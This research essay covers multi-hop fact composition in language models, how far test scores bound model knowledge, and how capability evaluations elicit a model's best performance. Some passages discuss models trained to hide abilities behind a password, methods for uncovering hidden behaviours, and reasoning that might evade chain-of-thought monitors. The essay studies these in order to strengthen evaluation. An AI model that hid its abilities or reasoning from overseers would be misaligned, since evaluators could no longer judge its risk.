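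The two looped models probably performed so differently because of their training data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the unpractised facts involved the same entities as the practised combinations. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, no entity in the second network had been a bridge during training, so training did less to make the model's two representations similar. Fu and colleagues propose an architecture, DiscoLoop, that adds the input form of the model's predicted words to the hidden states after each pass except the last. In tests with invented facts written in English, it correctly answered about 95% of the questions that combined facts from the unpractised network.

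### How much practice a model needs

Ordinary transformers can learn longer chains, but they need far more examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about 500 people with 20 kinds of relation. They increased the number of training questions in steps until a model answered over 80% of new questions correctly.

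| Hops | Practice questions needed | Possible questions | Share practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 16,000,000 | 12.5% |

Yao and colleagues found that each added hop multiplied the number of training questions needed by ten, although those questions were a smaller share of all possible questions. The main cause was the number of ways to combine relations. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough even for four-hop chains. Teaching the model shorter chains first also reduced the number of questions needed, but longer chains still needed more.

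Training a model to combine facts about some people may not help it combine facts about others. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For one group, they added texts that combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The other group appeared only in texts about single facts.

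Without the added texts, the models correctly answered up to 97% of single-fact questions about the second group, but only about 1% of two-hop questions. The researchers tried nine formats for the added texts, and the best raised two-hop accuracy to 76% on people from the first group whom the researchers had left out of fine-tuning. Two-hop accuracy on the second group never rose above 2%. In the best condition, the model still answered 82% of single-fact questions about that group correctly, so forgetting can't explain the failure.

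The 76% may overstate how well the model combines facts, because the added texts gave combined facts about the same people and the model may have memorised some of the answers. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts. Texts that always named the bridge left two-hop accuracy at 2% when used alone. This suggests that seeing written steps in training text is not enough to teach a model to answer without them.

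### From small models to frontier models

These experiments predict some of the failures in larger models. In Balesni and colleagues' tests with invented facts, GPT-4o had seen the second fact of each test pair only on its own, the same condition in which Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model failed. But GPT-4o also had little practice, since each bridge in the practised pairs appeared in only one combination. Wang and colleagues used about seven combinations for each single fact, and their model learned faster when they used more. GPT-4o's failure is therefore weak evidence about how models handle facts they have seen thousands of times in pretraining.

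The most capable models available combine many natural facts without writing out the steps. This is compatible with the need for practice, because ordinary text often combines facts. A biography that mentions "the capital of her home country" gives a model practice at looking up a capital after identifying a country. Writers less often identify a year by someone's birth and then ask what else happened that year. This may partly explain why the best models in Yang and colleagues' tests did much better when the bridge was a country than when it was a year.

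Questions that chain unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, are harder to explain this way, because a model is unlikely to have practised that exact combination. But it may have practised naming radon after reaching the number 86 in some other way, and there are only 118 elements to learn. The ordinary model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could also use a new first fact when it had practised the second.

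The success with Scala has at least two possible explanations. Pretraining may have made the model's representation of Scala as an answer similar enough to its representation of Scala as an input that the model can use either. Or the model may have already practised looking up Scala's creator after identifying the language indirectly. Researchers could test the second explanation by teaching the model an invented fact about Scala, such as the name of a mascot, and then asking for the mascot of Nadia's favourite language. A correct answer would show that the model didn't need practice using that fact as a second step.

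Karmim and colleagues found that increasing model size alone, from 124 million to 774 million parameters, did not improve results on the second group. But frontier models are far larger, and their training data contains many more combinations, so this result may not hold for them. Their architecture may also differ. If GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, as one report suggests, the experiments with looped transformers are a better guide to its behaviour than those with ordinary ones.

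The training experiments establish that a model can know both facts and identify the bridge but fail because it can't use the bridge for the second lookup. They don't show how many of a frontier model's wrong answers have this cause. To find out, researchers could search the public training data of a model such as OLMo 2 for second facts that appear equally often but are combined with other facts at different rates. If practice at combining facts matters as much as it does in the small models, OLMo 2 should fail more often on questions that need the rarely combined facts.

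## Is behaviour a lower bound on what a model knows?

Researchers often treat a model's test score as a lower bound on what it knows. Jiang (2019) made an early case for this in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*. A model that can't fill the blank in "Obama is a _ by profession" may succeed with "Obama worked as a _", so a single prompt can miss facts the model knows. Searching for better prompts raised accuracy on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, from 31.1% to 39.6%. *AutoPrompt* (2020), which describes how to generate prompts automatically, also treats prompting results as a lower bound.

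The slogan that behaviour is a lower bound on what a model knows combines the success claim, that a model knows whatever its behaviour shows, with the failure claim, that it may know more. Only the success claim is needed for behaviour to be a lower bound.

The success claim depends on this argument:

1. The model answers a question correctly.
2. It could not have done so without knowing the fact that the question tests.
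3. Therefore it knows that fact.

The argument for the failure claim is different:

1. The model answers a question wrongly.
2. A model that knows the fact can still answer wrongly, for example because the wording misleads it or it runs out of layers.
3. Therefore the wrong answer does not prove that it lacks the fact.

This second conclusion allows that the model may know the fact, but showing that it does requires other evidence, such as a correct answer to another prompt.

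Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine the opposite inference, from failure to a missing ability. A model with some ability should succeed at every type of task for which that ability is enough, so failure at one should make us less confident that it has the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning only when there is no equally good explanation of the failure on which the model still has the ability. There is such an explanation when a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry", because it may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters.

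### What a right answer shows

The success claim is weakest in its second premise. A model that has memorised a link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono can name the right spouse without having connected the song with Lennon, so its answer is no evidence that it knows who performed the song. Success on two-hop questions therefore puts a lower bound on what a model can output, but not on which steps it knows.

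Some researchers make the premise true by definition. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if it correctly answers the corresponding question. By that standard, the model knows that the spouse of the performer of Imagine is Yoko Ono, as a person might know a sentence by heart. But the definition doesn't imply that it knows the two facts a person would use to work this out.

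The same problem arises outside question answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan that learned to predict the next turn almost perfectly. Their performance collapsed when researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the predictions was also full of impossible streets, so the correct turns did not show that the models had an accurate map.

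Lucky guesses can also make a model's score overstate what it knows. Suppose a model knows 40 answers on a test of 100 questions with four options each, and guesses the other 60. It will get about 15 of those right and score about 55. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with luck by requiring a model's chance of solving a problem to exceed a set threshold. This requirement doesn't exclude shortcuts, because a memorised link can give the right answer every time.

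### What a wrong answer leaves open

In the compositionality gap, a model answers a multi-step question wrongly despite knowing both of the facts involved. This is evidence that a model can know more than it shows in reply to one prompt, but not that it can know more than it would show across all prompts, because it gives each fact when asked for it directly.

*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) classifies facts by how much a model's success depends on the wording of the question. A fact is prompt-agnostic if the model gives the right answer with a probability above a threshold of at least 50%, however the question is worded. It is prompt-sensitive if this holds for only some wordings, and unanswerable if it holds for none.

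A test score is a lower bound on what a model knows if knowing a fact means answering correctly under at least one wording of the question. If it means answering correctly under every wording, the score is an upper bound. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with one wording and 55 with another. It answers 45 correctly with both wordings and 70 with at least one. Under the first definition, the model knows at least 70 of the facts, and testing more wordings can only raise that number. Under the second, it knows at most 45, and testing more wordings can only lower that number.

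No prompt, however, can replace the decoding experiments, because a separate question about the song can't show whether the model identified Lennon in the run that failed. Decoding Lennon's name from a failed run helps explain why the model failed, but it doesn't reveal an extra fact that the model knows, because the model would also name Lennon if asked.

Facts that the model can't produce when asked directly are a harder case. Gekhman and colleagues found questions for which a probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a 0.3% chance per attempt would appear at least once in about 95% of such batches, since

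1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The missing answers were therefore probably even less likely, but this applies only to the one wording that the study used. Jiang's results show how much wording can matter, and Calderon and colleagues found that writing out their reasoning lets newer models recall many facts that they can't recall directly.

Further training might also bring out a missing answer, but it could teach the model the fact. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) therefore calls an ability latent only if prompting or steering (pushing hidden states in a chosen direction) is enough to produce it, and absent if the model needs training. This rule seems too strict for single facts. Training a model to answer questions about other manufacturers can't teach it who made one particular bus. If it then named the right company more often than a comparable model that had never encountered the fact,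 the training would have brought out something the model already had.

A fair test similarly has to exclude prompts that would let a model succeed without knowing the fact. For example, almost any model would give the right answer if prompted with "Repeat the words Volvo Buses".

Even with that restriction, the strong form of the failure claim remains unproved. It requires the model to know a fact that no permitted prompt brings out, and a finite search can't establish that no such prompt exists. The answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples are candidates for such facts.

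### Four accounts of "knows"

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, which affects both claims. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applied five philosophical definitions to language models. It also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred different definitions.

One of the five definitions of knowledge requires anyone who believes a fact to believe everything that follows from it. Under this definition, a model that can state who performed "Imagine" and whom Lennon married, but can't combine the two facts, doesn't know them taken together. A looser definition, based on the philosopher J. L. Austin, requires belief only in the relevant consequences, and only with high probability. Another requires the belief to come from aiming at the truth and not from luck. Fierro and colleagues see a step towards this in the work of Biran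 and colleagues, who removed questions that a model could answer without their essential words.

Researchers use at least four working definitions of what it means for a language model to know something. Gekhman and colleagues' question about which company produces the Volvo B58 bus, to which the correct answer is Volvo Buses, shows how these definitions differ.

**Answering under some prompt.** Gemma 2 9B usually answers "BMW". It would say "Volvo", one of the accepted answers, about 12 times in 1,000 attempts, too rarely to pass a 50% threshold. A prompt that mentions a bus might do better by ruling out the BMW engine.

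The probe ranked the right answer first in every pair, but the model's own scores did not.

On one account, a model knows an answer if the answer can be decoded from the model's internal states. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about total information makes this account too generous if any decoder is allowed, so the decoder must not itself contain the fact. Gekhman and colleagues' probe meets that condition because they trained it on other questions, but it shows only that the model's states indicate that an answer is right once someone has supplied it.

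A model that knows a fact should be able to use it in further tasks. For example, if it knows who made the B58, it should be able to name the country where that company has its headquarters. "Germany" would suggest that it was relying on BMW. "Sweden" would be weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because the word "Volvo" in the question could prompt that answer. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) defend a related idea, instrumental knowledge, which they define by a set of abilities and contrast with people's ordinary knowledge of the world.

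| A model knows a fact if | Gemma and the Volvo B58 | Does a reliable right answer guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| it answers correctly under some prompt | No, with the one wording tried | Yes |
| it ranks the right answers first | Yes by the probe, no by its own scores | No |
| a decoder can recover the answer | Only in the sense of recognising it | Yes, at the last layer |
| it can use the fact in further tasks | Untested | No |

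The last column shows where the success claim holds. The claim is true by definition on the first account. It also holds for decodability, because the model's output step is a decoder that reads the answer from the last layer. It fails for ranking, because a probe may rank a wrong answer above one the model reliably gives.

Behaviour also fails as a lower bound on the knowledge a model can use. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme but then can't apply it. The compositionality gap, where a model can state a fact but can't use it as a step in answering another question, is a milder example.

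### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday".

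Babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats than at one in which it rests on a surface. Firestone concludes that they know unsupported objects fall, and that poor motor control hides this knowledge when they drop their toys. But removing such an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, in case his vocal tract was all that kept him from speaking. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

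Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish performance from competence in machines without using the word "knowledge". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Each can occur without the other, as when an unprepared student cheats successfully or a well-prepared student fails from anxiety. A model that had memorised a giant table of sums would be like the cheating student, because it could not add numbers missing from the table.

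They describe three factors that can hide a model's competence. One is that a task may require more than the ability being tested. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested this on six models. To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher can also quote the phrase and ask which word should come next, but then the model must also understand a question about language. Measuring the probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly every test. Hu and Levy suggest treating those probabilities as the model's competence and its replies to prompts as performance.

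Limited computation is another factor. Millière and Rathkopf describe a looped model that had to work out whether glow sticks or jars were too big in a sentence about making lamps. After only a few passes through its layers, it ranked "jars" above the correct answer, "glow sticks", but more passes reversed the order. A model that identifies Lennon too late to look up his spouse may have a similar problem.

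The last is interference from another process. Some small networks learned a general method for a type of addition, but memorised answers kept spoiling their results until later training removed the memorised answers. The bridge, "John Lennon", may interfere similarly in the two-hop errors where it outscores "Yoko Ono".

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. According to Hu and Levy, he holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence and that more time or resources would not help it. They reply that models can correct errors when they are given examples or write out their reasoning. This reply works for models that are allowed to write before answering, but Katzir's point still has force when a model must answer in one pass, because the number of layers is part of the model.

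The dispute depends on what counts as ideal conditions, because a model may be competent only when the task allows written steps. In Zhang and colleagues' training experiments, the upper layers of a small transformer had never learned to look up the hometown of Ilse, an invented person. If the model may write "Ilse" and read it back, it can retrieve her hometown as an ordinary single fact, and its failure on the combined question is one of performance. If it must answer in one pass, a better prompt is unlikely to supply the missing lookup, and its failure resembles Nim's.

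Asking a model what it knows doesn't avoid these difficulties. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song (2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. The models did well, but Song found no evidence that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model's answers did.

### Information that nothing reads

One philosophical objection to the accounts based on decoding is that a system must represent a fact to know it, and a state represents a fact only if the rest of the system uses the information in that state. On this view, if no later layer uses the trace of Lennon that a researcher decodes, the trace is not a representation and so can't be knowledge.

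Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, supplies the main materials for this objection. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of hidden states represents a property:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a state could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

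A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher chooses successful probes that may resemble how later layers read the state, then edits the state so that all these probes become less certain, while changing as little else as possible. If the model does worse at the task, it was using the information.

The criterion for misrepresentation helps explain errors. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If a model represents Paul McCartney as the performer of Imagine and therefore names Linda McCartney as the performer's wife, it has misrepresented the performer. If Lennon can be read from the model's internal state but has no effect on the answer, the state meets only the information criterion.

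Other philosophers tie a state's content to its use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria and cites Daniel Dennett's view that what a state is about depends on its function in the system. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information one brain area formats for a hypothetical decoder may not be a representation if no other part of the system receives it, because it would play no role in producing or explaining behaviour.

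One reply draws on theories that explain representation as carrying information, as a thermometer carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses these theories to explain why probes are relevant to what models represent. But even if the reply is right about representation, it doesn't establish knowledge, since a thermometer doesn't know the temperature.

A better reply is that knowledge must be available to the system but need not be in use at the time. A person who knows Lennon's birthday still knows it while cooking dinner. Harding defines use relative to a task, so a model can use a piece of information in one task but not in another. In Anthropic's experiment with Spanish passages, for example, the model used the readable word "Spanish" to name an author but not to continue the text. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general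 account of representation should not depend on the task. For knowledge, it is enough that the model uses the information in some task.

This reply covers many unused intermediates, but not all. In Fu and colleagues' looped model, the bridge was almost perfectly readable after the first pass, yet the second pass usually couldn't use it until the researchers changed its form. The objection is right about that state, at least as an input to the second lookup. The model still knew the underlying fact, because it could state that fact when asked. The objection therefore counts against treating a decoded value by itself as knowledge, but doesn't apply to knowledge the model shows elsewhere.

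*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) raises the more sweeping objection that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. If this is right, both claims are false or meaningless as claims about knowledge, but researchers can restate them as claims about what a model can answer.

### The lower bound that survives

The most defensible version of the lower-bound claim uses the first account, on which knowing means answering correctly under some permitted prompt. Let A(p) be the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly with prompt format p. Let P be the formats that researchers have tried, and P* all the formats that the rules of the test permit. Then:

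max A(p) over P ≤ max A(p) over P*

Trying more prompt formats can't lower a model's best score, so its best score on the formats already tried is a lower bound on what it could score with others included. For the models Jiang tested, the original prompts gave a valid lower bound of 31.1%, and better prompts raised it.

The bound depends on measuring ability with the best format. *The Master Key Hypothesis* instead defines an ability by average performance over a range of prompts. If a model scores 80% with one prompt and 40% with another, its ability under this definition is 60%, and the score from the better prompt alone would overstate it.

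Before accuracy can indicate what a model knows, researchers must specify the questions and remove those the model could answer by guessing or by a shortcut. They must also state which prompts they permit, whether the model may write out its steps, and how often it must succeed. They should choose the best prompt on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another, because the highest-scoring of many prompts will have scored well partly by luck.

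If a model answers 60% of new two-hop questions correctly in a single pass, then, apart from sampling error, it can answer at least 60% of such questions under the best permitted prompt. This bound applies to final answers. To extend it to the bridge, the intermediate entity that connects the two hops, researchers would have to show that replacing Lennon with Beyoncé in the model's internal representation changes the answer to Jay-Z. The bound would cover only the questions on which such a swap worked.

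## Consequences for capability evaluations

A developer who wants to show that a model is too weak to do some kind of harm needs an upper bound on its ability, but a test score provides only a lower bound. If a model completes 20% of a set of tasks, a better prompt, better tools or extra training might raise that to 60%.

Let s be the measured score, c the highest score anyone could get from the model, and d the score at which it would become dangerous. The test shows that s ≤ c, but the developer needs c < d. To get there, the developer has to argue that c − s is no larger than some margin m, and that

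s + m < d

A score of 20% does not show that a model is below a danger threshold of 50% if better methods could add 30 points. Runs in which the model had the right intermediate result but still failed are a reason to expect a large gain, because a small change in setup might let the model complete the task.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind makes this argument, which they call an inability safety case. The company chooses tasks that stand in for harmful ones, sets a threshold score, and treats a lower score as grounds for not adding safeguards against misuse. Shah and colleagues call the simplest version of this reasoning naive because an attacker may put in much more effort than the company's testers did.

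*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests comparing the testers with the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than lone attackers, but not more than everyone who works on public models. The post therefore recommends estimating what a model can do under fixed conditions and repeating the tests as methods improve. This works while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Once the weights are public, the developer can repeat the tests but can't withdraw the model.

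### Four steps at 90% each

Suppose a model has to turn a folder of travel receipts into an expense claim. It must read the amounts, convert them to pounds, leave out anything the employer doesn't cover, and add up the rest. When testers give it each step separately, with correct inputs, it succeeds 90% of the time on every one. If the steps succeed or fail independently, it should complete

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

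of the claims. But on the full task it scores 20%.

The assumption of independence can't explain the difference. If the four steps always failed on different claims, the failures would spoil 4 × 10% = 40% of them, leaving a score of 60%. If they always failed on the same claims, the score would be 90%. So as long as each step works as often within the task as it does alone, the score has to lie between 60% and 90%. A score of 20% means that some step works much less often within the task, or that the task requires something the separate tests left out, such as deciding which steps to take.

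The evaluator can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the test | What a large improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Let the model write out its working | It ran out of layers, or couldn't carry results from one step to the next |
| Provide a calculator and a file for notes | It lost track of amounts or added them wrongly |
| Provide a list of the four steps | It didn't work out what the task required |
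| Fine-tune it on other complete claims | It lacked practice at combining the steps |

Decoding a model's intermediate results could show which fix to try first. If the converted amounts are readable in the failed runs but the correct total is not, giving the model a calculator is more likely to help than giving it clearer scans of the receipts. Brauer and colleagues found this pattern in DeepSeek V3, where both numbers being added were often readable after a failed addition.

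With human help, the success rate could exceed even 66%. Suppose a person checks each step and has the model repeat any that went wrong, up to three attempts per step. If the attempts are independent, a step fails all three only 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time, and the model and its helper complete 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% of the claims. Some of this success is due to the helper, but almost anyone can check an expense claim, so a realistic estimate of what users could achieve has to include that help. In a specialised field, few users could spot the errors, and the gain would be smaller.

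### Combining steps is an ability too

Scores on individual steps can also make a model look more capable than it is. The small transformers trained on invented facts often couldn't combine facts they knew, and written reasoning doesn't always solve the problem, as Alazraki and colleagues found with AgentCoMa. A developer who assumed that any model able to do each step could also do the full task would restrict many models that can't do it.

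Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives unreliable predictions for long tasks. With 50 independent steps, a success rate of 99% per step gives 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% for the whole task, while 98% gives 36%. Testers who try each step 100 times can't reliably distinguish 98% from 99%, so they don't know whether to predict 36% or 61%.

I would therefore use component scores to decide how much further elicitation (prompting, tooling or training meant to bring out a model's best performance) to do, not to estimate the model's ability. In the example, I would do much more elicitation on a model that scores 20% on the full task and 90% on each part than on one that scores 20% on the full task and fails most of the parts.

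### How testers try to bring out a model's best

Developers generally accept that they should evaluate models in a way that does not underestimate their full capabilities. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists this intention in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

METR (2024) wrote its guidelines for testers with autonomous agents in mind. They are meant to help testers estimate what a moderate amount of further effort could achieve without making all of that effort. Testers start with basic fine-tuning and good tools, practise on a set of development tasks, and sort the model's failures by how easily someone could fix them.

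Some failures are spurious, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, and have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Testers correct these even in the final test, or count the run as a success. METR classes wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept as a real failure. Testers try to fix such problems on the development tasks but leave them uncorrected in the final test. METR calls a third kind of failure a trade-off, because an easy fix for one task might worsen results on another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of its token budget, but telling it never to check would cause other errors. Testers can either correct these failures in the final test or try to fix them beforehand and accept what remains.

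How a failure is classified can depend on which tools the model has. METR lists difficulty with mental arithmetic as a real failure when the model has no alternative, but as a trade-off when it could have written code. By that standard, DeepSeek V3's failure to add two atomic numbers it had retrieved is a real failure in a test that demands an immediate answer, but would be correctable in a test with a code tool.

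METR had not tested whether these categories behave as expected, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Its *Autonomy evals guide* warns that the procedure can overestimate a model if testers mistake real failures for spurious ones, and underestimate it if a fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure that testers can correct. Failing to use a correct intermediate result is one such limitation, because the transcript of a wrong one-word answer doesn't show whether the model had found that result.

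METR's example protocol adds a safety margin for later improvements, corresponding to m above, to cover what testers miss. In preliminary experiments on the size of this margin, METR (2024) measured, among other gains, how much OpenAI's further training had improved agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

In a later evaluation, METR concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk of automating AI research or of spreading copies of itself out of control. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. But METR also relied on the result fitting the earlier trend and on the absence of risky changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or access to tools and resources. If a successor were a looped transformer, that trend would be a weaker guide to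 what it could do. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's published account.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One of its conclusions is that scaffolding remains a key factor in progress, according to a summary by the trade association techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, passes back the results and prompts it for the next action. An old score may therefore underestimate what the same model can do once someone builds a better scaffold.

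### How much elicitation changes scores

The largest measured effects come from fine-tuning. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how few parameters they could train and still bring out an ability. They chose a few parameters at random to train and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If the original model scored 40% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, the partly trained models would score up to 60% and about 78%, respectively.

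A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits, about the size of 200 characters of plain text. That is too little to teach a model much chemistry or law, so most of the knowledge behind the improvement must already have been in the model. Some of the improvement may come simply from learning the expected answer format. An evaluator should still count this part, because an attacker could teach the model the format just as easily.

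*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, measures the information a model takes in during training instead of the number of parameters. Its measure, excess description length, estimates how many bits of generalisable information the model has learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops the theory behind it. Bringing out an ability the model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. In controlled experiments, the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

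Prompting can fail to reveal abilities that fine-tuning recovers. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested this on models they had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting was enough to recover the ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering the hidden states was not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from a new type of model they had made more resistant to these methods, according to the paper's summary. They recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have enough access to the model.

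But fine-tuning can also fail if there are too few examples or if the examples teach a method that doesn't suit the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training the agents to imitate the experts could make them perform worse.

The evidence on how much scaffolds affect scores is mixed. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite a study in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of a set of terminal tasks, depending on the scaffold. They argue that such scores should be attributed to the model and its scaffold together. However, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no sign that the specialised coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI outperformed METR's default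 scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those default scaffolds is a simple loop in which the model acts and is shown the result.

These findings are compatible because a poor scaffold can greatly lower a good model's score, as the 60-point range shows, while replacing one competent scaffold with another may change little. METR's comparison is more relevant for estimating the margin that a careful tester should add.

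### What published tests leave out

Many published evaluations don't give readers enough information to judge how hard the researchers tried. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the tests, using a capability index on which GPT-5 scores 150.

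The median paper's models were 10.45 index points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This gap is uncertain because most papers didn't say when they ran their tests, so the audit estimated the dates. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. About half of all abstracts nevertheless stated their conclusions about "AI" in general.

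Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether written reasoning was on or off. In the rest, readers can't tell whether a model failed a multi-step question in a single pass or after writing out its steps.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so their audit doesn't measure how far scores would have risen with better elicitation. They do illustrate how small shortfalls might compound. If nine aspects of a setup, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning mode, each preserve 90% of a model's performance, the model achieves 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of what it could. As with the expense claim, this assumes that the factors are independent, and they acknowledge that in practice one factor can make up for another.

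### Could readable intermediates give early warning?

Suppose each new version of a model still fails almost every question of some two-step type, but the correct intermediate result can be read from the model's internals in more of the failures. An evaluator might suspect that the model will soon start answering these questions correctly.

Some of the training experiments support this. Ye and colleagues could decode most bridges before their model could use them, and Fu and colleagues' looped model needed only a change in the bridge's form. Decoding the bridges would have shown that these models were closer to success than their scores suggested.

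The same signal would also have given false positives for Zhang and colleagues' ordinary transformer, which found the right bridge but never learned to combine it with second facts it had not practised. A readable bridge shows at most that the model can do one part of the computation. Decoding could also miss an ability, as Johnston and colleagues' probes did.

Light fine-tuning may be a better early signal because it tests whether the remaining parts are easy to add. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) pursues the general idea. A method from November 2026, described in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), compares how easily different models learn the same behaviour. Researchers train a random fraction p of a model's parameters, usually for 100 steps, and score the model every 10 steps. They then divide by the score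 it reaches when all its parameters are free to change:

R = e(Mₜ,ₚ, D) / e(Mₜ,₁, D)

Here Mₜ,ₚ is the model after t steps with a fraction p of its parameters trained, D is the training data for the behaviour, and e is the score. If a model scores 30% when a small fraction of its parameters is trained and 60% when all of them are, R is 0.5. Researchers compare this with R for control models of similar size that they believe lack the behaviour. If R is only 0.1 for the controls, the first model was probably closer to having the behaviour before training. The method is meant to find hidden behaviours, but an evaluator could adapt it to abilities by using earlier versions of the same model as controls.

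To find out whether decoding adds anything, researchers could follow 200 types of two-hop question through successive saved versions of an open model such as OLMo 2. They would start from a version that knows the single facts but answers fewer than 5% of the combined questions in each type. For every type, they would record three things about the failed runs:

- how often the bridge is readable, with the controls for decoders that compute the value themselves
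- how often swapping the bridge changes the answer in the predicted way
- how far light fine-tuning on other questions raises the score

They would then predict in advance which question types a later version of the model will answer correctly more than half the time. Suppose that 50 types eventually pass, and that decoding flagged 60 types, including 40 of those 50. Decoding would have caught 80% of the new abilities, and a third of its flags would have been wrong. The researchers would still have to compare it with simpler predictors, such as accuracy on the single hops and the probability the model gives to the right answer. If those predict as well, decoding the hidden states is unnecessary for this purpose.

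A good result on two-hop questions would not be enough to build a practical warning system. With these questions, researchers know in advance which intermediate result to look for, such as "John Lennon". In a long technical project, nobody may know which intermediate results to look for, and few of them will be single words. Testers also need access to the model's internals, which outside organisations often lack.

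### With written reasoning and without it

Decoding would often give a warning too late, because a model whose intermediate result can be decoded can often already answer the question if it is allowed to write that result down. Decoding is more relevant to what the model will soon be able to do without writing.

Evaluators need to measure what a model can do both with and without written reasoning, because the two abilities bear on different risks. To estimate what a person could achieve with the model, they should allow written reasoning, tools and anything else that helps. Tests without written reasoning measure what the model can do without revealing it to a monitor that reads its reasoning. If a model completes 60% of a set of tasks with written steps and 15% without, it apparently needs to write out steps for most of the tasks it can do, which gives a monitor something to read.

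METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) offers some evidence that such monitoring works. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had done so. The result may not hold for every task, and future models might write in ways that help them compute but give a monitor little information.

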